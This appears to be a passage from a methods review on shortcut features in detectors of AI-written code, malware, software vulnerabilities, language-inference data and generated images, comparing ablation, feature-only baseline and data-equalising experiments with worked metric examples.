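The falls are similar, but they cannot be attributed to any one feature because the projects, dates and mix of flaws all changed together. Part of each fall may come from lower scores overall rather than worse ranking. Average recall fell from 75.3% to 57.7%, while the share of safe functions that the detectors did not flag rose from 73.5% to 79.3%. The detectors therefore flagged smaller shares of both flawed and safe functions, as they would if a threshold that suited the old data were too high for the new data. Reporting AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, alongside balanced accuracy would help separate a shift in scores from a loss of ranking quality.

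### Stripping comments from AI-written code alone

The edits described so far change both classes in the same way. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* edited only the AI-written samples, and its results seem contradictory at first.

The researchers collected 14,485 Python functions and 11,913 classes (a class groups data with the functions that work on it) from public GitHub projects. They gave each item's docstring to GPT-3.5, GPT-OSS, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for matching code. They kept only the items for which all four models returned complete, valid code, so that no model's detector had an easier set of tasks. A software tool then took 18 measurements of each function and 39 of each class, and a selection step removed those that overlapped too much, leaving 6 to 12. The researchers used CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting, to train a detector for each combination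 of model and type of code, eight in all.

They first ranked the features with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The ratio of comment lines to code lines was among the top three features in seven of the eight detectors. Deleting the comments might therefore let a developer pass off AI-written code as their own. To test this, the researchers set the comment measurements of the AI-written test samples to zero. They did not change the human samples or the detectors.

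In the table, the "direction" column gives the probability that a random AI sample has a higher comment ratio than a random human one, minus the probability that it has a lower one. It is positive if the model comments more than people do and negative if it comments less. The next column gives the comment features' share of total SHAP importance.

| Detector | Direction | Comments' share of SHAP importance | AUROC before | AUROC after |
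|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, functions | −0.138 | 29.5% | 0.681 | 0.985 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, functions | −0.193 | 37.2% | 0.714 | 0.994 |
| GPT-3.5, functions | −0.557 | 64.5% | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| GPT-OSS, functions | +0.214 | 48.5% | 0.795 | 0.850 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, classes | −0.025 | 19.9% | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, classes | +0.001 | 26.9% | 0.806 | 0.788 |
| GPT-3.5, classes | −0.027 | 29.8% | 0.887 | 0.903 |
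| GPT-OSS, classes | +0.358 | 23.0% | 0.808 | 0.490 |

Six detectors did better after the edit and one did slightly worse. The detector for GPT-OSS classes fell to the level of guessing, and its recall dropped from 75% to 31%.

The main explanation is the direction of the difference between the classes. Suppose a detector uses only the comment ratio. Three human files have ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three AI-written files have ratios of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The detector learns that a high ratio indicates AI, and its AUROC is 0.78, counting ties as half. Setting the AI files' ratios to zero puts them below every human file, so the AUROC falls to 0.

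Swapping the two sets of ratios gives the AI-written files fewer comments. The detector then learns that a low ratio indicates AI, and its AUROC is again 0.78. The same edit now makes the AI files look even more like AI, and the AUROC rises to 1. The edit makes one detector fail and the other perfect, although both depend completely on comments. Stripping the comments from both classes gives every file the same ratio, so the AUROC is 0.5 for both detectors.

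The results for GPT-3.5's functions fit this explanation well. These functions averaged 1.2 comment lines, compared with 9.6 in human functions, so removing the comments exaggerated a difference that the detector already used. GPT-OSS wrote more comments in its classes than people did, and removing them made the classes look human-written. The comment ratio's average SHAP value almost doubled, from 0.55 to 1.04, but the ratio now pushed predictions towards the wrong answer.

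Direction does not fully explain the results. GPT-OSS also commented more than people in its functions, but its detector improved. The researchers group this detector with three others that they say draw on a broader range of features. That is hard to reconcile with the SHAP shares, since comments account for 48.5% of the importance in this detector and only 23.0% in the one whose performance collapsed.

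Docstrings are a more likely explanation. The tool counts lines of documentation as comment lines, and the researchers chose only human functions that had a docstring, so human functions with no comment lines should be very rare in this dataset. If GPT-OSS sometimes left out the docstring, a decision tree could have learned to classify functions with no documentation as AI-written, even though GPT-OSS usually writes more documentation than people. The effect of this edit would then depend on which class has the lowest values in the training data, not on which has the higher average. The researchers could check this by measuring how each detector's output changes as the comment ratio rises from zero.

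Nobody could have predicted from the SHAP rankings which detector would fail. Comments had the largest share of the importance in the detector that became almost perfect, and the second-smallest share in the one that collapsed. The rankings average the size of each feature's contribution and ignore its sign, so they don't show whether an edit would push samples towards the human or the AI class.

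### What editing one class does to a test

Setting a measurement to zero only in AI-written samples adds information about the label, as any rewrite that treats the classes differently can. This is why AUROC could rise from 0.681 to 0.985 without retraining. The higher score does not mean that Claude 3 Haiku's original functions were easier to detect than they had seemed.

Removing comments from only the AI-written code is still a sensible test of evasion, because a developer trying to hide their use of AI could edit that code but not other people's files. The results show that deleting all comments and docstrings would help such a developer with GPT-OSS classes but backfire with most of the functions. They do not show that comments are unimportant to the seven detectors that kept or improved their scores, because testing that would require removing comments from the human-written code too.

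Even as a test of evasion, the result depends on the human samples. Many programmers write short functions without documentation, but the test set has few or none of these. If the detector for Claude 3 Haiku's functions treats missing documentation as strong evidence of AI, it might also flag many undocumented human functions. This problem would not affect the AUROC of 0.985, which measures only how well the detector separates the stripped AI functions from documented human ones.

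The researchers also tested the unchanged detectors on 846 functions and 555 classes from repositories created after 2024. AUROC fell by 26 points on average, and for functions by Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 0.714 to 0.372. A value this far below 0.5 means that features that indicated AI authorship in the old data tended to indicate human authorship in the new data. The researchers suggest that the models may have changed over time or seen the older human code during training, or that the new code may differ in length and complexity. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, just as the malware and vulnerability studies could not separate the effects of changing the source.

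### How the performance score changes a feature's importance

The detector in *From Tokens to Files* makes it possible to remove comments without retraining or rewriting anything by hand. The AI-adapted and human-adapted models that it combines are two copies of a small language model for code. For each token x in a file, it computes

s = log p_AI(x) − log p_human(x),

where each p is the probability that one of the copies gives to the token after reading what comes before it. If the AI copy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the human copy gives it 0.2, then s = log 2, or about 0.69, which counts towards AI. The file's score is the average of s over its tokens.

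The researchers computed this score with and without certain kinds of token. They compared 2,541 human files with 11,773 files that AI wrote in full or in part. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so these results are more relevant to current AI-written code than those on ChatGPT.

| Tokens in the score | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.837 | 47.1% |
| All except comments | 0.802 | 21.4% |
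| Comments only | 0.787 | 22.9% |
| Code only | 0.744 | 6.4% |

Removing comments lowers AUROC only slightly but eliminates more than half of the detections at 1% FPR. Both changes are larger than chance would explain. The researchers drew many random samples of the test files, compared results with and without comments on each sample, and obtained 95% intervals of 0.029 to 0.041 for the fall in AUROC and 20.7 to 28.1 percentage points for the fall in TPR.

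An ablation can lower AUROC only slightly while reducing TPR at 1% FPR to zero. Suppose there are 100 human and 100 AI-written files, and half of the AI files score higher than any human file. After an ablation, two human files move to the top of the ranking. Each human file appears in 100 of the 10,000 pairs that AUROC counts, so AUROC falls by at most 0.02. But at 1% FPR, only one human file can score above the threshold, so the threshold must be at least as high as the second human file's score. No AI file scores above that threshold, so TPR falls from at least 50% to zero.

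The choice of score can also reverse the order of importance. Training the two copies on a tenth of the data lowered AUROC by 0.055 and TPR by 19.1 points. Removing comments lowered AUROC by less but TPR by more, 25.6 points. The amount of training data therefore appears to matter more than comments when measured by AUROC, but less when measured by TPR.

This fall is larger than ordinary assumptions about the scores would predict. If both classes had bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, a drop in AUROC from 0.837 to 0.802 would lower TPR at 1% FPR from about 17% to about 13%. The real TPR starts much higher because the test combines easy and hard files. At this threshold, the detector caught between 74% and 80% of fully AI-written files, but only 6% of human files in which AI had filled gaps. Removing comments lowered AUROC by 0.018 on the partly AI-written files, which implies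 a drop of about 0.052 on the fully AI-written ones. The comments therefore seem to help most with fully AI-written files, which supply most of the detections.

The results also show that comments and code carry overlapping information. The detector's AUROC is 0.287 above chance on comments alone, 0.244 above on code alone, and only 0.337 above on all tokens together. AUROC gains do not normally add up, so this isn't an exact measure of the overlap, but it shows that the detector can identify many AI-written files from either kind of token. Comments are therefore neither the only source of the detector's success nor irrelevant to it.

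Leaving comment tokens out of the average may avoid some of the unfamiliarity of an edited file, because the remaining tokens keep their normal context if the language models still process the comments. If the researchers instead deleted the comments before scoring, the models processed altered files. The paper doesn't specify which method they used, and the choice affects how much of the fall in performance reflects lost information.

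The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion about vulnerability detectors. Li and colleagues trained PDBERT once on data with the natural share of vulnerable functions, about 3%, and once on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. On the test set from the same collection, training on the natural mix gave a higher F1 (23.7 compared with 17.2) but a lower balanced accuracy (57.9 compared with 78.3). The detector trained on the natural mix found only 17% of the vulnerable functions, while the one trained on equal numbers found 80%. An edit to the input that makes a detector raise fewer alarms could similarly improve F1 and lower balanced accuracy, so the feature would look harmful by one measure and useful by the other.

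### Is formatting what the detector uses?

*From Tokens to Files* also tested whether its detector simply recognises the tidy layout of AI-written code. One of its two tests used a separate classifier trained only on nine layout measurements, such as the average indentation, the share of blank lines and the share of lines with trailing spaces. This classifier's average AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.838 for the full detector. A classifier that received only the length of the file scored 0.56.

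The 0.60 result is a lower bound on what layout can reveal, though the researchers treat it as an upper bound. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and cannot learn, for example, that both very few and very many blank lines indicate AI. They acknowledge in the appendix that tree-based classifiers could extract somewhat more. Nirob and colleagues' random forest, which relied heavily on whitespace measurements, did far better on another dataset, so the amount of information in layout also depends on where the files come from.

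The other test removed the formatting and left the detector unchanged. At the "soft" level described earlier, which mostly removes stray spaces and extra blank lines, average AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.828. At the "hard" level, which also removes all indentation and every blank line, it fell to 0.802. Both levels leave every visible character in place, so the change in whitespace caused the entire drop.

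Some of the drop of 0.035 may still come from unfamiliarity, because the researchers did not retrain anything, and few Python files without indentation would have appeared in the training data of either copy of the language model. The drop therefore probably overstates how much the detector gains from information in the layout. Removing indentation lowered AUROC by 0.069 on files that AI had reorganised but raised it by 0.017 on files in which AI had filled in gaps. The researchers suggest that indentation acted as noise in the gap-filled files.

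Retraining gave a similar result on another dataset. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* cites a 2024 study by Idialu and colleagues, who trained a classifier to recognise GPT-4's solutions to programming-contest problems. Training it without features that are easy to manipulate, such as empty lines and whitespace, lowered its F1 from 0.91 to 0.89. The remaining features could make up for nearly everything that the omitted ones contributed.

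*From Tokens to Files* does not report TPR at 1% FPR for the reformatted files, so its evidence that formatting matters little is limited to AUROC. Removing all formatting lowered AUROC by 0.035, the same drop as removing comments, but removing comments also eliminated more than half of the detections at 1% FPR. The AUROC figures don't show whether formatting matters as much as comments at 1% FPR or much less.

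## Experiments that train on the suspected feature alone

A feature-only baseline is a classifier trained on the suspected feature alone, whereas an ablation removes one feature and keeps the rest. The layout-only classifier for AI-written code, described earlier, was a feature-only baseline. If such a baseline scores nearly as well as the full detector, the feature is enough to reach that score on that dataset.

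Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, divide the design into four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, reduces every training and test example to that part, trains a new model on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. Training a new model on reduced examples avoids the unfamiliar inputs that complicate tests of a fixed detector.

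The result means little without two other scores, that of guessing and that of the full detector. One way to combine them is to calculate how much of the full detector's gain over guessing the cue achieves alone:

share = (V(cue alone) − V(guessing)) / (V(all features) − V(guessing)).

In the toy detector with three independent cues, a detector trained on any one cue gains 40 of the full detector's 47.2 points over guessing, a share of 85%. The three shares add up to 254%, so a share of 85% does not mean that the cue accounts for 85% of the full detector's success. With two identical cues, each has a share of 100%, even if the full detector reads only one of them. Identifying that cue requires a fixed-detector test.

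### Hypothesis-only baselines in natural language inference

The design became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise might be "Animals are running" and the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors." The hypothesis alone should not be enough to answer.

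Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs, it was right 69.0% of the time. Always giving the most common answer scored 34.3%, and the best system that read both sentences scored 89.3%, so the hypothesis-only model achieved 63% of that system's gain over the most common answer. It beat the most common answer on six of the ten datasets tested, and on one of them it beat the best published system, by 86.6% to 80.6%.

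The way people built SNLI probably explains much of this. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they used some words more often with certain labels. For each word, Poliak and colleagues calculated the share of hypotheses containing it that had a given label. If 90 of the 100 hypotheses containing "nobody" were contradictions, the share would be 0.9, and a classifier could label most of them correctly without the premise.

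Two other groups found the same weakness in SNLI in 2018. A year earlier, Schwartz and colleagues had reached the best result on a story-completion test using only the writing style of the possible endings and ignoring the story.

### A malware detector that reads only package names

Tegegn and Rubin applied the idea to Android malware in October 2026, after taking unusual care to clean their data. They collected 115,558 apps from AndroZoo, half of them malicious, dated 2011 to 2023. All came from Google Play, so both classes had the same source. They also collected 35,754 malware samples from VirusShare, dated 2012 to 2022, and paired them with the same number of harmless AndroZoo apps from the same years.

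The researchers kept only the latest version of each app. They labeled an app harmless if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it and malware if at least five did, and they dropped apps flagged by one to four engines. They then split the data into overlapping windows of two training years and two test years, with ten windows for AndroZoo and eight for VirusShare.

Of the 158 detectors in their literature review, 27 had public code. They set aside two that needed to run the apps, and only ten of the other 25 worked without major repairs. They chose six of these ten. Drebin and RevealDroid use tables of an app's properties. MamaDroid and MalScan use the pattern of which functions call which others. InterpretDL turns an app's bytes into a greyscale image, and DetectBERT applies a language model to the app's code.

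Tegegn and Rubin added a seventh, deliberately naive classifier called SIM. Android code consists of classes, which programmers group into named packages. SIM lists an app's classes and keeps only the package part of each name, so App.OrderBuzz.Cache becomes App.OrderBuzz. Each package name becomes a column that contains 1 if the app has that package and 0 otherwise. SIM keeps the 1,000 names that carry the most information about the label and fits a linear model to them. Tegegn and Rubin ran Drebin with 1,000 columns and the same type of model, so comparing the two classifiers mostly compares their features.

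A package name does not determine what an app's code does, and a developer can change it without changing the app's behaviour. Yet SIM's F1 was only about 5 points below that of Drebin, the best of the six detectors, on average across all windows. SIM also beat every detector in the AndroZoo window that used apps from 2018 and 2019 for training and apps from 2020 and 2021 for testing.

The small average gap is stronger evidence than SIM's win in one window. Tegegn and Rubin note that every tool comes out ahead on some metric in at least one window. The tools' F1 scores also varied unusually widely in the window SIM won, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, compared with under 5 in most others.

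The experiment does not show why package names work. Many packages belong to ready-made libraries, and malware authors reuse their own code, so the names may reveal who built an app and which libraries it uses. Keeping only one version of each app would not remove this cue, since one author can publish many apps. A detector that relies on it could work for years on apps by known authors, then fail on apps by new authors or by known authors who rename their packages.

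It also doesn't show that the other six detectors rely on package names. Drebin could use some of the same information, because it records an app's components, whose names usually include a package. Tegegn and Rubin point out that the detectors tend to do well and badly on the same windows and make many of the same mistakes. On one of the hardest windows, Drebin and RevealDroid both misclassified 72.9% of the apps that at least one of them misclassified. The detectors may share a shortcut, or the test apps may be hard for any detector trained on older apps. Renaming the packages in the test apps and rerunning each detector would be a more direct test.

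### App size, mixed sources and time

As described earlier, the two classes in the VirusShare data come from different collections, and the detectors scored higher on this data. To see how much such a source mismatch can reveal, Tegegn and Rubin measured how well app file size alone separates the classes.

The metric was average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each possible size threshold, weighted by how much recall each threshold adds. When the classes have equal numbers of examples, random guessing scores about 50%.

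| Measure | Both classes from AndroZoo | Malware from VirusShare, harmless apps from AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of harmless apps | 17.3 MB | 17.5 MB |
| Average size of malware | 14.3 MB | 7.3 MB |
| Average precision of size alone | 51.6% | 72.3% |
| Malware caught, first test year | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Malware caught, second test year | 67.4% | 83.8% |

Size is almost useless when both classes come from AndroZoo, and fairly informative when they do not. The last two rows, which average over the six detectors, also suggest that the source of the data matters. On the AndroZoo data, the detectors caught 12.9 points less of the malware in the second test year than in the first, compared with only 2.2 points less on the mixed data. Tegegn and Rubin suggest that the difference between the collections outweighed the changes in malware over time. A quirk of a collection can stay the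 same for years while the malware in it changes.

Some of the higher scores on the mixed data may instead reflect malware that really is easier to recognise. The AndroZoo malware had to get into Google Play, so it may resemble ordinary apps more than malware that spread by other routes. To check this, researchers would need VirusShare samples that had also appeared on Google Play. Testing the two kinds of malware against the same harmless apps would not be enough, because the collections would still differ.

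Time leakage occurs when the training data contains information from after the date of the test apps. If a researcher splits ten years of apps at random, a detector can learn a malware family from its 2016 samples and then detect a 2014 sample using information that was not available in 2014. The time-ordered windows prevent this. Some hindsight remains in the labels, since Tegegn and Rubin took all the antivirus verdicts from January 2025 to make them more accurate. A company training a detector in 2014 would have had less accurate labels.

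An app's age can also be a cue to its label. The average harmless AndroZoo app grew from 5.3 MB in the earliest window to 30.9 MB in the latest. If a dataset paired malware from 2012 with harmless apps from 2020, file size would separate the classes well, and so would any system function that Android introduced between those years. A detector could then score highly by estimating an app's age. Tegegn and Rubin avoided this by taking equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps from each year.

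### Compile timestamps in Windows programs

A date inside the file can act as the same kind of shortcut. Every Windows program has a field for the time it was compiled, but nothing forces the value to be correct. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared this timestamp with the date VirusTotal first received the file, for 2.9 million programs in the malware dataset EMBER2024. The median gap was 203.5 days for harmless programs and 3,157 days, over eight years, for malicious ones.

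They also defined "obviously bad" timestamps, such as zero, a date after the file's first submission, or an exact value shared by at least 1,000 files. In the training data, 24% of harmless programs and 45% of malicious ones had such a timestamp. They did not train a malware detector on timestamps alone, but these rates give a rough baseline. With equal classes, a rule that calls every file with an obviously bad timestamp malware would be right 61% of the time on the training data and 58% on the test data. Obviously bad timestamps are therefore a real but weak shortcut, though a classifier given the exact date might do better.

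The study also shows that such a feature can be hard to remove. Raff and Kapoor deleted the timestamp column and trained a classifier on the remaining 2,567 columns to predict whether the timestamp had been obviously bad. It reached an AUROC of 0.994. One column recorded the gap between the program's signing time and its timestamp, and many others contained traces of the tools that built the file. Removing only the timestamp column and retraining a malware detector would therefore be a poor test of how much timestamps matter.

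Unreliable dates also make time leakage harder to prevent. When Raff and Kapoor sorted programs by timestamp, or by dates that their models predicted, the order correlated at most 0.22 with the order in which VirusTotal first received them. They conclude that researchers still need first-seen dates from outside the file. Tegegn and Rubin instead dated Android apps by compile time, because earlier work had found plausible compile dates more reliable than VirusTotal's dates for Android. If either kind of date is wrong, some "future" files end up in the training data.

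### Finding security flaws by counting words

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects security flaws in code, and found that its dataset contains tokens that occur in only one class. A linear classifier that counted short sequences of tokens scored better than the network on the same data.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse and colleagues extended the test to three popular datasets. They reduced each function to word counts, which discard the order and structure of the code, and trained a gradient boosting classifier on them. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the classifier's F1 with the best published results. The column for flagging every function is calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset, assuming the test sets have the same share, and does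 not appear in the paper.

| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | F1, flagging every function | F1, word counts | F1, best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

BigVul is the clearest case, since word counts achieve 88% of the best detector's gain over flagging everything. On Devign, the F1 scores of word counts and the best detector are close, but flagging every function scores higher than word counts, so accuracy is more informative. Always answering "safe" is right 52.1% of the time, word counts 63.2% and the best detector 67.6%, so word counts achieve 72% of the best detector's gain over always answering "safe". On DiverseVul, word counts are barely better than flagging everything.

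Risse and colleagues had a further reason to distrust the high scores. They inspected 300 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed a flaw in 151. In all 151 cases, the function alone was not enough to tell whether the flaw was real. They acknowledge that they did not prove that the best detectors rely on spurious cues, but later call such cues the "only plausible explanation" for the detectors' performance. That goes too far, because a function that copies data without checking its length is more likely to be flawed than one that copies nothing, even if confirming the flaw requires the rest of the program. Some of what a detector learns from a single function may therefore be sound but incomplete evidence.

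Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, used a much smaller set of features, describing each function by 23 numbers such as its counts of loops, local variables and `goto` statements. On PrimeVul, a dataset of about 224,500 C and C++ functions, a classifier trained on these numbers had an F1 of 20.3. UniXcoder, the best of five language models they fine-tuned on the same task, had 20.7, and random guessing had 4.4. They repeated each experiment ten times, and the difference between the classifier and UniXcoder was well within the variation between runs.

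They then ran both designs on the same features. Trained on the number of local variables alone, the classifier kept over 90% of its F1 with all 23 features, and seven other features each gave more than 75%. But leaving out any one of the 23 and retraining caused no significant drop. Many of these features probably measure function size, because longer functions tend to have more variables, loops and branches. Running only the leave-one-out study would have made the number of local variables look almost irrelevant, and running only the feature-only study might have made it look indispensable.

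### Testing whether the full detector uses the cue

Equal scores do not show that two classifiers use the same information, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for signs that the language models rely on something like the 23 numbers. They recovered most of the numbers from the models' internal representations. Adding the numbers to a model's input changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average, and the models' outputs correlated with the numbers.

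The researchers' last test came closest to an intervention. They took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history and measured how the 23 code metrics and the model's output changed between versions. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variation in output changes for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. For the two largest models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, the figure was close to zero. Code metrics were enough to beat these two models' scores, but the test gave no evidence that the models depended on the metrics.

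The researchers call the dependence in the smaller models causal. But a real change to a function alters its words, its logic and sometimes the flaw itself as well as the counts, so the test cannot show which of these affected the model's output. Inserting unused variables would change one count with fewer side effects, though it would also make the code less natural, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

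*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tests whether language inference models ignore the premise when the hypothesis alone predicts the label. Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a hypothesis-only model had answered correctly and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer. Models trained on both sentences could use the premise to override a strong cue in the hypothesis. A model given both sentences therefore does not necessarily ignore the premise, even when a hypothesis-only baseline succeeds.

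The answer can also differ between models on the same data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied language models that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. The creators of one dataset injected an error into each run, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

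Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, so the reasoning ended later but the error stayed in the same place. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on these labels, fell 4.2 points from an accuracy of 58.8%. Smaller models trained on the labels fell between 31 and 99 points from accuracies between 99.7% and 100%. Detectors are more like the smaller models, because their training also rewards using whatever predicts the label.

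They also propose scoring the full model only on examples the cue-only baseline gets wrong. On another dataset, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw one step at a time were each right on 82 of 163 failures, but both were right on only 36. GPT-4.1 was right on 57% of the failures the classifier missed, so it was clearly using something else. Tegegn and Rubin could do the same by testing each malware detector on the apps SIM misclassifies.

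### When a feature-only baseline fails

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a baseline trained on part of the input does no better than guessing. Feng and colleagues showed this by constructing a version of SNLI with a shortcut that needs both sentences. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise word was A, the hypothesis word B meant that the premise implied the hypothesis, F meant that it contradicted the hypothesis, and D meant neither. The other two premise words, C and E, gave B, D and F different meanings. Either code word alone therefore gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. As in the exclusive-or example, a baseline trained on only one of the two parts cannot detect the shortcut.

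They found a milder case in the real data. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples the first model had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". In the most similar training examples, a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. Those examples are labeled as contradictions, so "camera" predicts that label even though it hardly justifies it.

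Building a dataset to defeat such baselines does not solve the problem either. SWAG, a multiple-choice test, uses wrong answers chosen because they fooled a set of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a stronger language model that saw the whole input, soon solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues warn that a dataset made this way may be only hard enough to fool the baselines.

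Researchers usually accept the objection and keep the method. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in language-inference datasets, agrees that a score near chance does not guarantee data without cues. Feng and colleagues themselves still recommend the baselines as a sanity check. They compare each one to a test of a single hypothesis about how a model could cheat, and note that nobody can list all such hypotheses in advance. A researcher can at least test combinations of features that are plausible for the data, such as comments together with type annotations, using a learner that can find interactions between them. Word counts did badly on DiverseVul, and Risse and colleagues write that the dataset may contain fewer exploitable cues, but that their result is not definitive proof.

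## Experiments that make a feature equal in both classes and retrain

In an equalising experiment, researchers remove a shortcut from the dataset and then train a new detector. A feature-only baseline can reveal the shortcut but doesn't remove it. For example, if 80% of AI-written files and 20% of human-written files have comments, a researcher can rebuild the dataset so that half the files in each class have them. The new detector still receives the comments as input, but their presence no longer indicates whether a human or an AI wrote the file.

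Researchers can remove some features, such as comments in code, but they can only make others equal in both classes. Every picture has a size, for example, and every text has a length. JPEG compression permanently discards detail, so researchers can't undo it and can only compress the pictures in the other class too.

There are several ways to equalise a feature:

- Give every input the same value, for instance by compressing all pictures at one setting. This requires an edit, with the side effects described earlier.
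- Select examples until the feature has the same distribution in both classes. This changes no file but shrinks the dataset. With 100 files per class in the example above, only 20 human files have comments and only 20 AI files lack them, so at most 80 of the 200 files can stay. If the classes do not overlap at all, selection is impossible.
- Add counterexamples, in which the feature points to the wrong class.

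Equalising a feature and deleting it can give opposite results on the toy detectors from earlier. When two cues are identical, deleting one does not change accuracy because the detector uses the other. Selecting files so that one cue is equally common in both classes makes the other equally common too, and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. In the exclusive-or case, comments are already equally common in both classes, so equalising them changes nothing, while deleting them lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Removing that shortcut by selecting files would require making each combination of comments and type annotations equally common in both classes.

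As with deletion, removing a shortcut this way lowers the detector's score on test data that contain the same shortcut and can raise it on data that don't.

### Compression and image size in GenImage

The clearest example is the work of Grommelt and colleagues on generated images. They tested whether existing detectors used compression and then whether they used size, before retraining the detectors on matched data.

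For each of GenImage's eight generators, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to separate that generator's pictures from photographs. When they compressed the test pictures at quality 95, a mild setting, average accuracy was 53.9%, close to guessing. The detectors still classified photographs about as well as before, but labelled most generated pictures as photographs.

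Compression can also damage the traces that generators leave. To check whether that explains the fall, Grommelt and colleagues used uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. The detector trained on Midjourney pictures classified 80.45% of them correctly. This rose to 94.84% after compression at quality 95, 99.95% at quality 80, and 100% at quality 60. Lost generator traces therefore cannot be the only explanation. The test does not show which effect of compression the detector responds to, since JPEG both adds block patterns and smooths fine texture.

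Size was a plausible shortcut because each generator produces pictures of one size, from 128×128 pixels for BigGAN to 1024×1024 for Midjourney, while the photographs vary. ResNet-50 first resizes every picture to 224×224, which can leave traces that the network picks up. A typical photograph of about 450×450 pixels shrinks by half, while a 256×256 generated picture hardly changes. As expected, the BigGAN detector did worst on very small photographs and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones. The researchers tested detectors retrained with matched compression, because the original ones classified photographs of every size almost perfectly from compression alone.

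To match compression, they kept only photographs saved at quality 96, the most common setting in the collection, and compressed an equal number of generated pictures at the same quality. They could not have selected their way to a match, because no generated picture was a JPEG. The new detectors coped better with compressed test pictures, but not well:

| Quality of the test pictures | Accuracy, trained on original data | Accuracy, trained on matched data |
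|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

At quality 60, even the new detectors performed close to chance. Compression that heavy may have destroyed the generators' traces, or the detectors may have failed because they had trained on only one quality setting.

To match size as well, Grommelt and colleagues kept photographs whose sides measured between 450 and 550 pixels. Too few photographs matched the other generators' picture sizes, so they retrained only the detectors for the three that produce 512×512 pictures: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. They also balanced picture subjects between the classes and cropped every picture to 450×450 before shrinking it. The training set fell from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. They repeated the experiment with Swin-T, a different network design. The table gives accuracy averaged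 over the test sets of all the generators.

| Training generator | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, matched | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16% | 83.90% | 74.14% | 85.90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27% | 83.39% | 74.93% | 86.80% |
| Wukong | 71.61% | 80.93% | 73.20% | 84.80% |
| Average | 71.68% | 82.74% | 74.09% | 85.83% |

Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points on average with less than a quarter of the training data. The gain was as large as 41 points for one pair of generators, but detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong's pictures. A detector that had learned to treat 512×512 pictures as generated was right about Wukong, which produces that size, and wrong about generators that produce other sizes. Removing this shortcut therefore lowered the score on Wukong and raised it on the others. The old score on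 Wukong had overstated how well the detectors recognised generated pictures, though some of the 7-point loss may also come from the smaller training set.

The 11-point gain cannot be attributed to any one factor, because compression, size, subject balance, cropping and the number of pictures all changed. Matching compression alone had improved performance across generators only slightly, so most of the gain probably came from the later changes. The researchers also compressed the generated test pictures at quality 96 for the matched detectors, but almost certainly left them uncompressed for the original detectors, since compression would have pushed those detectors' scores towards 50%. This difference favoured the original detectors, so it cannot explain the gain.

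Even the slight gain from matching compression alone surprised the researchers. Every generator in GenImage has the same format mismatch, so a detector that relied on it should have transferred well from one generator to another. The researchers suggest that without the shortcut, the detectors had to learn traces of generation, which survive resizing better. They also suggest that the shortcut was more specific than whether an image had been compressed. Diffusion models trained on JPEG files imitate compression traces, so the detectors may have learned to tell real traces from one generator's imitations, which would transfer poorly.

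A common remedy is to compress training pictures at random. Grommelt and colleagues argue that this reduces the bias without removing it. The two classes' quality settings overlap more but still don't match. Photographs also end up compressed twice and generated pictures only once, which leaves different traces in each class.

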